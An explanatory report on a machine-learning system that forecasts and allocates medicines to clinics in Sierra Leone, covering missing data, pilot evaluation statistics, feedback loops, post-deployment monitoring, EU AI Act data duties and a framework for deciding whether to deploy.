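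The only digital records of demand were the monthly amounts dispensed, as recorded in DHIS2, which covered at most 37 months for each product at each facility. An earlier study of eight medicines, *Decision-Aware Learning for Optimizing Health Supply Chains* (Chung, Rostami and colleagues, 2022), found that on average 40% of a facility's observations were missing or unreliable.

The 2026 paper describes the data as missing not at random (MNAR) because the gaps are concentrated in poorer areas with too few staff. If that were the only pattern, the data would be missing at random (MAR) once the model included a measure of poverty. But they could still be MNAR, because understaffed clinics may also stop recording when more patients come.

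The system deals with the gaps in two ways. It trains one model for all medicines and another for all supplies, using every facility together, so a clinic with few records can borrow a seasonal pattern from clinics with many. It also pulls forecasts toward an estimate based on population:

expected demand = C × r × p.

Here p is the number of people a facility serves, r is the share who are women and children, and C is the average demand per eligible person for that product. To estimate p, the researchers combined population maps, travel times and satellite images of vegetation, which can indicate human activity. They then added an artificial record containing the population-based estimate for each facility and period, and trained the model on a weighted mix of real and artificial records.

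The pull is strongest where real records are scarce. In a simplified version for a single clinic, with n real records and artificial records that together count as much as w real ones,

forecast = (n × average recorded demand + w × population-based estimate) / (n + w).

Suppose two clinics each have an average recorded demand of 40 packs and a population-based estimate of 80, and w is 10. The forecast is 50 packs for the clinic with 30 usable records and 73 for the clinic with two.

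This corrects each clinic's share of demand better than it corrects the total. The researchers estimated C from the same DHIS2 data, so if clinics nationwide record too little, the population-based estimates will also be too low. This error does less harm when the agency is dividing a fixed stock than when it is deciding how much to buy. The estimates also assume that equal numbers of women and children need equal amounts of medicine, which will be wrong where malaria is unusually common or patients travel past their nearest clinic.

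### Missing values and empty shelves

Before training, the researchers deleted records in which the opening stock, deliveries, amounts dispensed and closing stock did not add up. They also deleted the highest and lowest 5% of values, and records in which every quantity was zero, because those records probably came from a default setting. These rules remove many errors, but they could also remove a true zero or a month of exceptional demand.

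Stockouts cause a different problem, because a clinic that runs out of medicine records what it dispensed, which is less than what patients needed. Chung and colleagues dropped these months from the training data so that recorded consumption would equal demand in the remaining months. But stockouts are most likely when demand is high. Suppose a clinic has 100 packs each month and patients need 60, 80 and 140. It records 60, 80 and 100. The true average demand is 93, but keeping the third month as recorded gives 80, and dropping it gives only 70. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that dropping stockouts can make the training data unrepresentative, and they rely on the population-based estimates to reduce the effect. A statistical model could instead treat demand in the third month as "at least 100".

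The last part of the system uses the forecasts to decide how much to deliver to each facility. During training, it gives more weight to facilities that are likely to run short, because an error at a well-stocked clinic rarely changes a delivery. It then divides the available stock to minimise expected unmet demand, which for each facility is the amount by which demand exceeds its stock plus deliveries, or zero if there is enough.

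On held-out records, this left 98% less unmet demand than the spreadsheet did. However, the test used recorded consumption as a stand-in for demand, so it excluded patients who left without medicine. It also did not include a version of the system without the population-based estimates, so it does not show how much those estimates helped.

### What happened in the pilot

The pilot began in June 2023. The government had already fixed the amounts for the other 11 districts, and the five pilot districts shared the remaining stock. Officials could override the system but followed it closely. The overlap between recommended and actual deliveries ranged from 0.89 to 1 across the pilot districts.

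The analysis compared 312 facilities in the pilot districts with 746 elsewhere, using synthetic difference-in-differences. This method weights the comparison facilities so that their earlier trend matches that of the pilot facilities, then measures how far the two groups diverge. The outcome was recorded consumption of the allocated products, measured in standard deviations.

| Analysis | Coefficient | Standard error | Increase in consumption |
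|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, missing values dropped | 0.116 | 0.046 | 19% |
| Gaps filled from patterns in the other data | 0.037 | 0.014 | 15% |
| Gaps filled with each product's average | 0.067 | 0.031 | 21% |
| Gaps filled from population | 0.076 | 0.028 | 27% |
| Only products with similar rates of missing data | 0.132 | 0.058 | 18% |
| Comparison with products allocated in other ways | 0.095 | 0.022 | 18% |

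The result is promising but much more modest than that of the offline test. As a rough guide, if clinics had been meeting 58% of demand, a 19% increase would take them to 69% and cut unmet demand by about a quarter. The government extended the system to the whole country from the third quarter of 2023. It costs $30 a month to run, and according to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service, it now covers more than 70 products.

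### How far to trust the 19%

The coefficient and standard error imply a wide margin of error, with an increase of between about 4% and 34%. They also imply a p-value of 0.012, which fits the "p < 0.05" in the paper's table but not the "p < 0.01" in its text.

Even this range is probably too narrow, because the calculation appears to treat facilities as independent although the lottery chose districts. If changes at facilities in the same district were correlated at just 0.01, adjusting for this would raise the standard error to 0.059, and the interval would reach zero. A comparison of neighbouring facilities on either side of district borders also found an increase, of 21% to 30%, but it used the same five pilot districts. The team has published the facility records as *Data from* (2026), so other researchers could repeat the analysis with districts as the unit.

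The estimates with filled gaps agree less closely with the main estimate than their percentages suggest. Their coefficients are between a third and two-thirds of the main one, but the percentages are similar because filling the gaps also lowered the baseline. The 27% estimate is also weakened by how its gaps were filled. The researchers used the smaller of the clinic's estimated demand and its calculated delivery, which was the new system's delivery once that system was in use. If the new system sent more medicine to clinics that were short, the filled-in consumption would rise even if no patient received the extra medicine.

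Chung and colleagues also checked whether the pilot had changed how much data was missing. They found no significant effect overall, but opposite changes in different products can cancel out. After the pilot began, the share of missing data differed significantly between the two groups of districts for 13 of the 36 products, compared with 11 before. For the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, 22% of values were missing in the pilot districts and 68% elsewhere, although the two figures had been similar earlier. The researchers repeated the analysis using only products without a significant difference, and consumption still rose by 18%. Unequal rates of missing data are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but the missing values themselves may still have differed between the groups. A tipping-point analysis could show how low the missing consumption in the pilot districts would have to be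 for the gain to disappear.

The pilot's outcome data came from DHIS2, which also supplied the model's training data. Clinic staff did not know about the pilot, so they had no reason to inflate their figures to make it look successful. But a clinic that receives more stock has more to account for, and may record lost or expired packs as dispensed. Patient interviews would have been a more independent measure.

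Nobody observed unmet demand either. The researchers argue that if demand is fixed and clinics don't waste medicine, each extra pack dispensed reduces unmet demand by one pack. They looked for signs that clinics were rationing or over-dispensing and found none, although they had only monthly totals. When they assumed some of this behaviour anyway, the estimated gain fell to 16%. Demand may also rise when patients hear that a clinic has medicine, so more people would receive treatment but the number turned away might not fall.

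If the remaining stock shared among the pilot districts was larger than what they usually receive, consumption could have risen under any method of dividing it. Comparing total deliveries to each group with earlier quarters would help show whether it was larger.

Finally, the pilot tested the whole system rather than the correction for missing data alone. Consumption rose by 36% at hospitals and larger health centres, but the 10% rise at small health posts could be due to chance. Some small posts may lack the staff to use more medicine, and *Behind the Paper*, an account by the study's first author, describes finding small clinics closed. Consumption also rose by 32% at facilities the researchers classed as under-served. However, that group included any facility with a recorded stockout since 2020, about three-quarters of all facilities, and would miss a clinic that never recorded its stockouts.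 Separate results for the facilities with the fewest usable records would better test whether the population-based estimates helped.

### How using a model changes the records

Sierra Leone's system retrains each quarter on the consumption that clinics record, so each delivery affects the data behind the next one. If a clinic's patients need 100 packs but it receives only 60, it will record a consumption of 60. If nobody notes the stockout, the model will learn to predict a need of 60.

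Staff who learn that higher recorded consumption brings larger deliveries may also start to exaggerate the figures, and the ministry could mistake the increase for further success. The pilot could not test for this because staff did not know about it.

When a model directs inspections, it determines which buildings get new records. Suppose East and West have equally many unsafe buildings, and each inspector finds five a month. Last month six inspectors worked in East and four in West, so the records show 30 unsafe buildings in East and 20 in West. Guided by a model trained on these records, the city will send six inspectors to East again, and the next month's records will seem to confirm the model's prediction. If the city instead sends all ten to the district with the higher count, it will record no new problems in West. To prevent this, the city can send some inspectors to randomly chosen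 buildings and use their findings to test the model.

Effective action can make a good model look wrong. If 40 of 100 flagged clinics would have had outbreaks but early treatment prevents half of those outbreaks, the records will show only 20. A model retrained on these records will predict a 20% risk, and the ministry may then withdraw the treatment that was preventing outbreaks. The ministry should therefore record every action it takes because of a prediction, so that developers can tell a prevented outbreak from a false alarm. If there is too little stock to treat every flagged clinic, choosing among similar clinics by lottery would also show what happens without treatment.

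### What to monitor and when to stop

There is little established practice to follow for managing a system after deployment. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, found that experts widely recommend monitoring but have not agreed on how often to check or when a result should trigger action. It cites a study in which 84% of frameworks for introducing medical AI covered planning, but only 24% covered improvement after deployment. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* likewise found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor or retire their models.

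A ministry has to write its own monitoring rules, and should do so before launch, when nobody yet has a success to defend. Each month, it should check how completely each district reports the label and main features, how large the forecasts are, and how often officials override them. Each quarter, it should compare the forecasts with a small random audit that includes months with no reports.

Not every alarm should stop the system, since monthly checks of 16 districts would produce about ten false ones a year by chance. A single alarm should prompt a visit. The ministry should stop using the model in the affected area if

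- auditors confirm an error large enough to change decisions,
- a new form or software setting changes what a blank means, and nobody has retested the model,
- a group receives less help than under the old method, and an audit shows that its need has not fallen, or
- the random audits themselves stop, for example because the money runs out.

The ministry can realistically stop using the system only if staff have another method to fall back on, so it should keep the old spreadsheet working or have a simple allocation by population ready.

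### Legal duties on data gaps

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets explicit duties on missing data. The European Commission's *Article 10* summarises the main requirement as high-quality data that are relevant, representative and free of errors, although the Act itself adds "to the best extent possible". The text in *Article 10 data and data governance* also requires developers to state what they assume the data measure, and to identify gaps that prevent compliance and how to address them. They must examine possible biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as in the inspection example.

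These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. High-risk systems already in use by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The regulation also allows developers and users of AI to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Without such data, an agency may be unable to check whether its records cover each group.

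Many of the systems discussed here might fall outside Article 10 even in Europe. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, a law firm's guide to the Commission's draft guidelines, explains that Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services, including healthcare. That heading probably covers a means test like Kenya's, but probably not a forecast that divides medicine between clinics, because the forecast doesn't judge any individual's eligibility. The European Commission also gives examples that fall outside it, such as a tool that only recommends which official should assess an application. A ministry that wants a medicine forecast to meet Article 10's standard will have to require this in its own contracts.

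### The decision

Article 10 requires developers to identify data gaps, but an agency still has to decide which gaps should prevent a launch. The table shows one way to decide.

| Possible failure | Evidence required | Who supplies it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label does not measure what the agency wants to predict | True outcomes for a random sample of cases | Programme staff and outside auditors | Refuse if nobody can measure the true outcome even in a sample |
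| Facilities stop reporting in unusual months | Register counts from randomly chosen silent months | An audit team from outside the district | Deploy if every plausible result leads to the same decision; otherwise collect more data |
| Some people or sites have no records | A survey or census compared with the records, group by group | The statistics office | Limit the system to groups that the records cover, and serve the others another way |
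| Payments or targets distort the label | Recounts and interviews with patients | Auditors who gain nothing from the result | Collect more data and retrain on checked records |
| The model fails in particular places | Results on an audited test set, by area and group | Evaluators who did not build the model | Limit the system to places where it passes |
| Live data differ from the training data | A silent trial with audited outcomes | The developer and the ministry's data team | Collect more data, correct the fault and repeat the trial |
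| Acting on the predictions does not help | A staged rollout with an independent outcome | Outside evaluators | Deploy if people benefit; refuse if a trial large enough to detect a useful benefit finds none |
| Using the model distorts later records | A funded plan for random audits after launch | The ministry and its finance office | Refuse if there is no money for the audits |

The amount of evidence an agency needs before deploying a system depends on what the system replaces and how easily the agency can undo a mistake. Sierra Leone was replacing a crude spreadsheet, and officials could override each delivery and correct a bad quarter in the next one. Extending the system after a short pilot was therefore reasonable, although keeping a few randomly chosen districts on the old method for longer would have given much clearer evidence. An agency that sets charges for poor families or decides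 who gets a benefit needs stronger evidence before it starts, because correcting the model later does not make up for food or treatment a family has already gone without.

Someone whose job does not depend on the launch should have the power to refuse deployment. Kenya's government went ahead with its means test despite a written warning about it from its own consultants.
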